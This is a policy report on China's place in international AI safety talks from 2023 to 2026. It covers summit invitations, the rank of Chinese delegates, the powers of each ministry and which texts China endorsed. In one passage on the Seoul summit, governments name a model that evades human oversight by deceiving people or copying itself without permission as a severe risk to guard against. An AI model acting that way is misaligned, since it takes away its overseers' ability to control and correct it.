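# China's participation in international AI safety talks: attendance, rank and technological rivalry

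## The forums, the rank order and why China's place is disputed

Since November 2023, governments have met regularly to discuss how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. China has usually attended. Some hosts have given its delegates full access, while others have admitted them to only a few sessions, and some groups of states meet without China.

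The dispute over China's place starts with the fact that two countries, the United States and China, dominate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. No third country comes close. A safety agreement without China may therefore fail to contain the risk, and companies that obey it can object that their main foreign rivals do not have to.

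Including China also has drawbacks. The two rivals may accept only a text too vague to commit either of them to anything. Agreement may also come too late. The same UN panel estimated that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which is roughly a three- to eightfold increase in the year between the last two big summits. Some also fear that Chinese delegates, or the institutions behind them, would use talks on testing and security to learn American companies' secrets. In a 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

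An agreement without the United States would have a larger gap than one without China, and China is not always the reluctant party. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

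### How far behind Chinese models are

The leading Chinese models are mostly a few months behind the leading American ones. Many of them are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score of any model, 368.

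The lag depends a good deal on the date chosen. It was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open model. Kimi looked even closer at its October launch on a different index from the same tester. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models at 53. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, though that figure covers the best open-weight models from any country. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

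China leads among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi. This matters for the argument about participation because nobody can recall weights once they are public. If only American companies accepted a safety rule, users anywhere might be able to download a Chinese model of similar ability a few months later that was not subject to the rule. However, the gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores, and an American official who expects the computing gap to widen the score gap will see less need to bargain.

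### Five kinds of forum

Here, a forum is any recurring meeting or body where states discuss AI safety, or any unofficial gathering that feeds into one. There are five kinds, and they differ most in who chooses the invitees.

The best-known forum is the summit series that began at Bletchley Park in England and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. It has no charter or fixed membership, so the host government decides whom to invite, to which sessions, and what to discuss. Participants at Bletchley wanted a summit every six months. The Seoul summit kept to that schedule, but Paris came nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The Seoul cohosts, South Korea and the United Kingdom, reused the Bletchley guest list but invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Such an invitation, to some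 sessions of a meeting but not others, is partial access.

Clubs of allies, by contrast, choose their own members. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also attends. The country that holds the yearly presidency picks the guests. France held it in June 2026 and invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, along with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. The head of an AI company could therefore have lunch with the leaders at a summit where China had no seat. Pax Silica, a newer, American-led club, works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and part of its purpose is to counter Chinese AI. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit.

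China needs no invitation to AI talks at the United Nations, because it is a member state. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 members. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Open membership does not guarantee that governments will send senior officials or that the talks will focus on safety. The United States took part in the Geneva session at working level, with a speech by a senior adviser from the White House science office. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first (help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use or govern AI), whereas most of the other groups that submitted views ranked safety first. Many governments want access to AI rather than limits on it, and a forum that includes all of them has to make room for that.

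Bilateral talks need only two governments to agree, and they are the one kind of forum in which China can block American participation as easily as the United States can block China's. In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported this from a White House fact sheet. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

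The last category is unofficial talks, where the organisers choose individuals rather than states. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between scholars, scientists and former officials Track 2; Track 1.5 mixes the two. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, belong to Track 2. Such meetings often follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Because Chinese professors at these meetings do not speak for their government, they can suggest ideas that a Chinese diplomat could not, but nobody can hold the government to those ideas.

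China also hosts forums of its own, where Chinese officials decide whom to invite. The main one is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held each July in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement in 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### The Chinese order of rank

Whoever gets the invitation, the Chinese government decides whom to send. The level of representation, meaning the rank and ministry of the person who heads the delegation, is one of the few things outsiders can observe about how seriously it takes a meeting. From the top, the ranks that matter are these:

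1. President and party leader. Xi holds both posts. The power lies in the party post, that of general secretary of the Communist Party.
2. Politburo member. The party congress of 2022 produced a Politburo of 24 people. Seven of them, including Xi and Premier Li Qiang, form its Standing Committee, the innermost circle.
3. Vice premier. The premier runs the government and has four vice premiers, each of whom supervises several ministries.
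4. Minister. This is the head of a single ministry, or of a body of equal standing such as the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency.
5. Vice minister. A ministry has several, and each looks after part of its work.
6. Ambassador. An ambassador represents China in one country or at one international organisation.

The list only approximates seniority, because Chinese officials can hold both party and government rank, and party rank counts for more. All four vice premiers who took office in 2023 also sat on the Politburo, and one of them, Ding Xuexiang, sat on its Standing Committee. As foreign minister, Wang Yi would be at the fourth level, but he joined the Politburo in 2022 and so outranks other ministers. China gives its ambassadors in a few major capitals the rank of vice minister and most others a lower rank.

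Rank limits what a delegate can promise. A vice minister of science can speak for the science ministry but has no authority over the foreign ministry or the internet regulator, while a vice premier can settle disputes between ministries. An ambassador usually lives in the host country, so sending one takes Beijing very little effort. An ambassador's presence can therefore indicate low interest, or just that senior officials in Beijing were busy.

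### Five acts of participation

News reports that China "joined" an AI summit may refer to receiving an invitation, attending, speaking, endorsing a text or carrying it out. An invitation reflects the host's decision more than China's. The level of attendance also varies, since a government can send a junior official or skip part of the programme. The United States, for example, skipped the leaders' portion of the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

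What a delegate says may not match what the government endorses. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI in a summit speech, but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China. In all, 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control was also a spoken statement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which serves as the Chinese readout (a government's own published account of a meeting), has one sentence on it, among others on trade, drugs and Taiwan.

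A state that endorses a declaration is listed as supporting a text without legal force. This differs from signing or ratifying a treaty, though news reports often use "sign" for both. Carrying out the commitments is what would reduce the risk, and it is the hardest step for outsiders to see. Some commitments are easy to check. The Bletchley summit set up a panel of experts to report on the science of frontier AI, and an interim report appeared in time for Seoul. The New Delhi Declaration is harder to check because it gives few operational details and it is unclear what would count as breaking it.

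The acts also do not have to come in order. A government can endorse a text and change nothing at home, or refuse to endorse it and still require its companies to do much of what it recommends. Counting Chinese endorsements or American refusals would therefore be a poor way to judge how each country's laboratories behave.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1–2, 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorse the Bletchley Declaration. |
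| May 14, 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. |
| May 21–22, 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the AI Seoul Summit. |
| November 16, 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| February 10–11, 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; China endorses the final statement, and the United States and the United Kingdom do not. |
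| July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes WAICO in Shanghai. |
| October 30, 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea. |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi; the United States and China both endorse the declaration. |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Trump makes a state visit to Beijing. |
| June 15–17, 2026 | G7 leaders meet in Évian, France, with AI executives among the guests. |
| July 6–7, 2026 | The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its first session in Geneva. |
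| July 17–20, 2026 | China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai; 29 countries sign the agreement to found WAICO. |
| September 24, 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. |
| December 2026 | The United States hosts the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. |

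## How a host invites China and limits its access

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit during a spying scandal. Police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing earlier in 2023, and the arrest became public that September. Heren (2023), in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*, quoted the man's statement that he was "completely innocent" and China's description of the claims as a "witch-hunt". Prosecutors later charged him, then dropped the case in 2025 before trial. MI5, the domestic security service, had also warned the governing Conservative Party that some would-be MPs could be spies.

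Prime Minister Rishi Sunak complained to Premier Li Qiang about interference in British democracy at the G20 summit in India. Soon afterwards, on September 19, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly announced that China would be welcome at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI countries. According to HuffPost UK, he said Britain's China policy was to protect British institutions, align with partners, and engage with Beijing where that served the national interest. The access rules for the Bletchley summit reflected a similar mix of aims.

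Some of the fiercest critics were in Sunak's own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". On October 26, a week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. But Bob Seely, a Conservative member of the foreign affairs committee who also wanted a tougher China policy, called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*).

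Sunak kept China's invitation but limited it to part of the summit. The Guardian reported beforehand that he was considering barring Chinese officials from half of the event. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded by quoting experts who accused the British government of bowing to the China hawks in parliament. By late October, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would take part only on the first day and that the second was for like-minded countries. Host governments use "like-minded" for the allies and partners they invite to restricted sessions.

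China also seemed to be leaving itself room for a late withdrawal. It accepted the invitation, but a week before the summit Sunak admitted that he could not be completely certain it would send anyone. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) linked the doubt to the US decision on October 17 to tighten export controls on advanced AI chips.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the U.K. AI Safety Summit. He spoke at the opening session on November 1 and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (Tang, 2023), Wu offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides" and called for a larger role for developing countries in AI governance. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel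 of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed to two parts of the speech as aimed at Washington. Wu defended the open release of AI models, and he said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American controls on chip exports.

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the same day and may have had some say in the wording. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that Britain had circulated a draft to attendees and that officials still had to settle the final text. If China received the draft, it had time to object.

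### Where was Wu on the second day?

The official programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed two parallel meetings for November 2. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps".

Two UK government statements published that day list different countries. *Safety Testing* (2023), which came out of Sunak's meeting, names ten countries, the European Union and ten AI developers, but not China. They agreed to work together on testing new models for dangerous abilities before and after release. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists China among the countries represented at Bletchley Park, which would support the expert report on the science of frontier AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua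 Bengio.

Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph on November 2, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day. Sunak avoided the question and said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged. The next day, however, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had been present on November 2 too, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023). Two further versions appear in eNCA's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (a report from the news agency AFP) and in Horsfall's opinion piece *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*.

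| Account | China on November 2 |
|---|---|
| Forrest and Devlin, a week before | No invitation to the second day |
| UK government, testing statement | Not among the participants |
| UK government, science report statement | Among the countries represented, and in agreement |
| Chinese science ministry, in Reuters | Wu attended a ministerial meeting |
| AFP, in eNCA | No invitation to the more sensitive closed sessions |
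| Horsfall | Officials attended, but had no invitation to one meeting on safety and security risks |

Most of these accounts are consistent if Wu was in Donelan's meeting while Sunak's group met elsewhere. In support of that reading, the ministry described a ministerial meeting, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) credits "Digital Ministers" with the commitment to the science report, which China supported. But it is still an inference. Reuters took the ministry's statement to refer to the meeting Sunak chaired, and neither government clarified this. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

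Which room Wu was in affects how to read China's absence from the testing plan. If he sat with Sunak's group, China heard the proposal and declined to back it. If he was with Donelan, nobody may have asked him. Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry would not say why it "did not agree", a phrase that implies a refusal the public record doesn't establish.

Reuters offered several possible reasons for Britain's silence. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would hold some sessions together, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may also have wanted to show a united front behind the testing plan. Protocol may have been another reason, since Wu was junior to the US vice president and the European Commission president, who both attended.

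### Seoul: in the room, off the text

The hosts of the AI Seoul Summit separated the sessions more clearly by holding them on different days, so no Chinese delegate had to wait elsewhere in the building while the others met. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a leaders' meeting by video on May 21, 2024. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, and the hosts invited China only to that meeting.

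Britain was also much more open about China's presence than it had been six months earlier, when officials would not say whether Wu had been in the room. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said China had taken part in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies, and had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety".

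China did not endorse the ministerial statement from the AI Seoul Summit. The opening paragraph of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, and China is not among them. The British press release gives the same list, as does *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japanese document also lists 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and all of them except China adopted the statement.

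The Chinese government did not sign at Seoul, though it is easy to think that it did. Sixteen AI companies signed a separate set of safety commitments on the first day, which did not commit their governments. The British press release mentions China as one of the places those companies came from.

The ministers' text went further than the Bletchley Declaration. The governments said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and would try to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Their two examples of severe risk were a model giving meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to share test data and good practice through their AI safety institutes,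 the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Ten countries and the EU signed a narrower statement of intent on cooperation between those institutes.

It is unclear why China stayed off the list, since the British press release gives no reason. One possible clue is the statement's second paragraph, where the ministers wrote that they were building on the priorities discussed at the leaders' session on day one and now wanted to implement them. By signing, China would have endorsed a plan to carry out the conclusions of a meeting it had not been allowed to attend.

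Across the two summits, China supported both texts that came from the whole gathering, the Bletchley Declaration and the plan for a science report. It is missing from the testing plan, which came out of a restricted session, and from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which built on a restricted session. China was also not invited to the Seoul leaders' session, which produced the Seoul Declaration and the statement of intent on safety institutes without it. This pattern suggests that access matters, but the texts are few, and the testing plan and the Ministerial Statement also set out more for governments to do than the Bletchley Declaration had. Beijing might have refused to discuss risk thresholds even if it had been invited to every session.

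### Testing the case against an invitation

Truss made the fullest case for keeping China out in her letter, which City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes at length. She argued that China would not honour its agreements and that Britain should work with its allies instead. She also made a security argument by drawing a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment Britain had decided in 2020 to remove from its 5G networks. Other Conservatives developed this argument, saying that attendance would give Beijing information and standing.

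Truss wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. Her opponents mostly didn't dispute this. Horsfall, who thought Sunak was right to invite China, allowed that it "may well be true". Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers, which doesn't require the attempt to succeed. Drexel raised a similar worry to Truss's without assuming bad faith. He told Henshall that American diplomats complain about China subordinating shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its wider contest with the United States.

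A better reply is that China may limit AI risks for its own reasons. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, points to the Third Plenum decision, in which the Communist Party set out its long-term economic and social plans. The decision called for a regulatory body focused on AI safety and linked the subject to national security. So China may act against a danger it sees at home even if it breaks promises to foreigners. But the decision came after Bletchley, so Sunak could not have used it as evidence. China would also still have to create the regulator and have it stop dangerous releases.

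The premise also mattered little in November 2023, because the Bletchley Declaration had no legal force and contained few specific promises to break. It would be a strong objection to a treaty that relied on Chinese restraint with no way to check it. Singer's own list of proposed work with China includes research on how to verify developers' safety tests.

The strongest answer to concerns about allies is that they already had places to meet without China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, draws on a small expert workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, held before the summit. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, since the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, would leave it out by default and the United Nations would struggle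 to make progress. They also thought it was better not to delay, because Chinese AI policy was still easy to influence but might soon become harder to change, and Beijing would be more likely to accept rules it could regard as partly its own.

Truss could fairly reply that the allies got more done by themselves. The G7 announced a code of conduct for AI developers two days before Bletchley, and the summit's most concrete agreement, the testing plan, came from the session without China. But the plan doesn't cover Chinese models, because the governments accepted a role in seeing that outside testers examine frontier models "developed within their countries". It could make American and European models safer and still leave a terrorist free to use a Chinese one.

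The security argument combines two separate concerns, the information China could gain and the standing an invitation gives it. On information, Seely, who supported the invitation, said China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". How much it could see depended on the session. The first day consisted of speeches and roundtables on topics such as misuse and loss of control, and the organisers had promised to publish the conclusions. Huawei is a poor comparison because a supplier inside a phone network has continuing access to something sensitive, while a delegate at a roundtable does not. The risk would be higher in technical exchanges on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Singer, who calls the invitation "ultimately correct", still warns Britain to check that such exchanges do not improve Chinese AI. The later American accusations of theft mostly concern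 access to the models themselves, which attending a summit does not provide.

The critics were largely right about standing. Wu was able to criticise American chip policy, politely, from a British stage. Tang's article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* mostly quotes Western figures on how much China's presence mattered. Elon Musk said that without the Chinese the exercise would be "pointless". Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, said that "for the really big global catastrophic risks, we need to have China on board".

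Britain also gained standing from the visit. Several G7 leaders were planning to stay away, and Chatham House argued beforehand that Chinese participation would help Britain assert a role in global AI governance. Donelan called China's decision to attend a "massive" gesture, which suggests Britain saw it as a favour. Duncan Smith's claim that engagement makes Britain look weak doesn't account for this benefit.

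Even GovAI's workshop did not reach a consensus on inviting China, and one attendee opposed it. Garfinkel and Heim listed three possible drawbacks: other participants might lose enthusiasm, disagreement might increase, and people might avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room. They thought smaller side meetings could partly solve these problems, and Britain adopted roughly that arrangement.

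### What partial access gains and costs

The clearest benefit of a closed session for the host is that allies and companies can talk freely. Sunak's group discussed testing models for abilities that bear on national security, with the heads of competing AI companies present. They probably would not have had the same conversation in front of a Chinese vice minister. Outsiders cannot know whether closing the session prevented any leaks. It protected only the discussion, because Britain published the conclusions that day.

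Limiting China's access seems to have helped the hosts less at home than they may have hoped. Truss demanded that Sunak withdraw the invitation, even though the Guardian had already reported that he might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit. The limits may have reassured some critics, but Seely, a China hawk who welcomed the invitation, did not mention them in the comments Forrest and Devlin quoted. They also caused a new embarrassment when the Chinese ministry announced that Wu had attended on a day for which Britain had not listed him.

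The slight to China did less damage than was threatened in the Global Times article. China attended the Seoul summit six months later on the same terms, and in October 2024 Singer reported that Chinese leaders "repeatedly praise" Bletchley's role. By mid-2026 the two governments were holding their own talks on AI. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that one round included China's main economic planning agency, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and that the two sides agreed to keep in touch about global AI governance.

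Leaving China out of the drafting is probably the more serious drawback. The testing statement described cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". The participants hoped to bring in more countries, but China would have been joining a scheme that its rivals had designed. The Garfinkel and Heim workshop had warned that Beijing would be inclined to reject principles written without it. Events in Seoul are consistent with that warning but do not prove it.

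A host could reduce this drawback and still keep its closed session. Britain circulated a draft of the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit, and China endorsed the final version. If a later host wants China to support a text that builds on a leaders' meeting, it could send Beijing the draft early enough to change it before the ministers meet. The allies would have to accept some weaker wording, and China might still refuse, but its refusal would then be easier to interpret.

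## What rank, ministry and signature show

China sent a vice minister to Bletchley Park in 2023 and a vice premier to Paris in 2025. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), remarked on the rise in rank and asked what it meant for China's part in global AI governance. Rank alone can't answer that, since a senior delegate may come as a courtesy to the host, and a junior one may arrive with full authority to endorse a text. Five questions give a better idea of how much a government's participation is worth:

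1. Can the delegate commit the state? Rank matters less here when officials have agreed the text beforehand, because an ambassador with instructions can then endorse it just as well as a vice premier.
2. Does the delegate's ministry control the matter at home? If not, the delegate has to persuade another ministry after the summit, and that ministry may never have wanted the promise.
3. Does the delegation include technical experts? Diplomats can agree that AI should be safe, but they need help to judge whether a proposed test for dangerous abilities would work.
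4. Did the government help draft the text? A government that negotiated the wording has had to decide what it can accept.
5. Did anything follow? This could be a new rule, a budget, a shared test or a further meeting that would not otherwise have happened.

What follows matters most, but it can take years to find out. The other questions only help to guess at it sooner.

### What each Chinese ministry can decide

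No single ministry runs Chinese AI policy. Tanner and colleagues list five central bodies that organised the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference with the Shanghai government: the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries of foreign affairs, industry, education and science. The following week, the industry ministry hosted the digital and AI ministers of the APEC countries, and the Cyberspace Administration of China held a separate high-level forum on AI.

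The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, has the most direct power over AI products. It led work on China's 2023 rules for generative AI and issued them with six other bodies. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover models used only inside a company, so they give the regulator little power over a system that is dangerous before release.

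The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecoms companies, oversees industrial standards and plans the growth of the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees ethics reviews. Some projects, such as those involving highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's health, need a second review by outside experts. In 2023, a government reorganisation moved the science ministry's responsibility for high-tech industry to the industry ministry.

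The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and much of the trade negotiation with Washington. In 2020 the commerce and science ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The Ministry of Commerce does not decide which AI models Chinese companies may release at home.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates for China and explains its positions, but it cannot order an AI company to run a test. It also has no authority over the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi.

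The ministry a host should want therefore depends on what the host is asking for. A vice minister of science is a sensible person to agree to a shared report on the science of frontier AI, as Wu Zhaohui did at Bletchley. To get a promise to test models before release, the host would need the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry in the delegation, or someone senior enough to get their agreement afterwards.

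### Paris: a vice premier endorses, a vice president does not

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation to the AI Action Summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, a title Wu had not held at Bletchley. China could hardly have sent anyone with much more authority, other than Xi or Li Qiang.

China sent an official of Zhang's rank partly because France was the host. Xi had visited France in May 2024, and the two governments had issued a joint statement on AI in which China said it was willing to take part in the French summit. The Chinese foreign ministry presented Zhang's trip as fulfilling that understanding. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang met President Emmanuel Macron on the first day, passed on Xi's greetings and talked about the next 60 years of relations between their countries. Macron thanked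 Xi for sending a special representative. Beijing might not have sent a vice premier to the same summit in a country it was less keen to court.

Zhang supervised industry, information technology and work safety. Work safety concerns accidents in places such as mines and factories, and has little to do with the safety of AI models. Geopolitechs reviewed his domestic inspection tours from October 2023 to October 2024 and found that he repeatedly urged manufacturers to adopt AI. He was the right official to discuss the spread of AI through the economy, which took up most of the discussion at the summit.

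The statement committed its endorsers to very little on safety. They listed six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not take up the Seoul ministers' plan to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for Paris. Their plans on risk were to keep addressing threats to the integrity of information and keep working on transparency.

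Several passages suited China. The endorsers favoured open AI models and help for developing countries, two causes that Wu had promoted at Bletchley. They also named the 2025 World AI Conference, China's event in Shanghai, among the next milestones for following up on their commitments. France and many other endorsers also wanted open models and wider access, so these passages don't show that Chinese officials influenced the wording.

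China endorsed the text, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The published list of endorsers has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, which runs sustainability events, reported 63 endorsers, 61 of them countries.

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation. Chen and Goh, writing for Reuters before the summit, said the delegation would not include technical staff from the American AI Safety Institute. Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off", and the United States then refused to sign the statement, as CGTN's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* reported. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

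China sent a very senior official to endorse the Paris statement, whose endorsers reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. China already supported this plan, and the UN's members had agreed to it in 2024, so although both were at work by July 2026, the Paris statement probably deserves little of the credit.

### New Delhi: nearly absent, and on the list

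A year later, on February 19, the Chinese vice minister of science and technology Chen Jiachang addressed the plenary of the AI Impact Summit, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The institute credits its report to the Chinese science ministry. In an article published the next day, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Perrigo (2026) wrote from Delhi that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the same week as Chinese New Year. He also described China as India's strategic adversary.

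Both reports can be true because they describe different things. Perrigo was writing about a summit that drew hundreds of thousands of people over six days and was partly a trade fair. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind posed for photographs with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and American companies announced deals. A vice minister's speech and a small group of officials would have been easy to miss amid all this. China still endorsed the declaration, which did not require a large delegation.

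The holiday is a good explanation for the missing Chinese companies, since much of China stops work that week, but it explains Chen's rank less well. Wu, whom China sent to the first summit at Bletchley, was also a vice minister of science, and no holiday had kept his seniors away. Chen's rank was normal by that standard, and Paris looks like the exception. Poor relations with India may also have discouraged a more senior visit to New Delhi, but nobody outside Beijing can tell how much each cause mattered.

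On some of the five questions, China did better in New Delhi than the press coverage implied. Chen's delegation included people from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the embassy, and two Tsinghua researchers served as experts. One, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". I-AIIG reported that he joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. The other, Wang Jingyu, attended the working group's meetings and a side event on the science of frontier AI safety.

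Liang's group covered resilient, innovative and efficient AI, the subject of a set of voluntary guiding principles that the summit produced. In the declaration, governments recognised these principles as a guide, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The account of Liang's role is better evidence of Chinese involvement in drafting than anything from Paris, although it comes from his own institute and does not show which of his suggestions were kept.

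Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. On security, the governments said that deepening their understanding "remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". This undemanding wording helps explain how the United States could endorse the text a day after Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

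The number of endorsers differs between sources mainly because governments kept joining. On February 21 there were 88, which Daily Sabah broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations. Two days later MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gave 89. On February 24 the Indian technology ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the 21st, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). If the earlier breakdown was right, that makes 89 countries and two organisations. The 81 in the headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) looks like a mistake, since the article itself gives 88.

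### Attending without endorsing: the military AI summits

China has twice sent a delegation to a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and then declined to endorse the resulting text. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, which brings together officials, companies and academics. The summits cover AI in weapons and command systems, so they overlap only partly with the safety of frontier models. But China and the United States have had to decide three times whether to endorse a REAIM text, and the combination of their decisions has been different each time.

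China and the United States both endorsed the statement from the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023. Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* reported that Tan Jian, the ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation. He argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and he objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that the United States brought its own framework. Each country therefore endorsed the statement while promoting an alternative to it.

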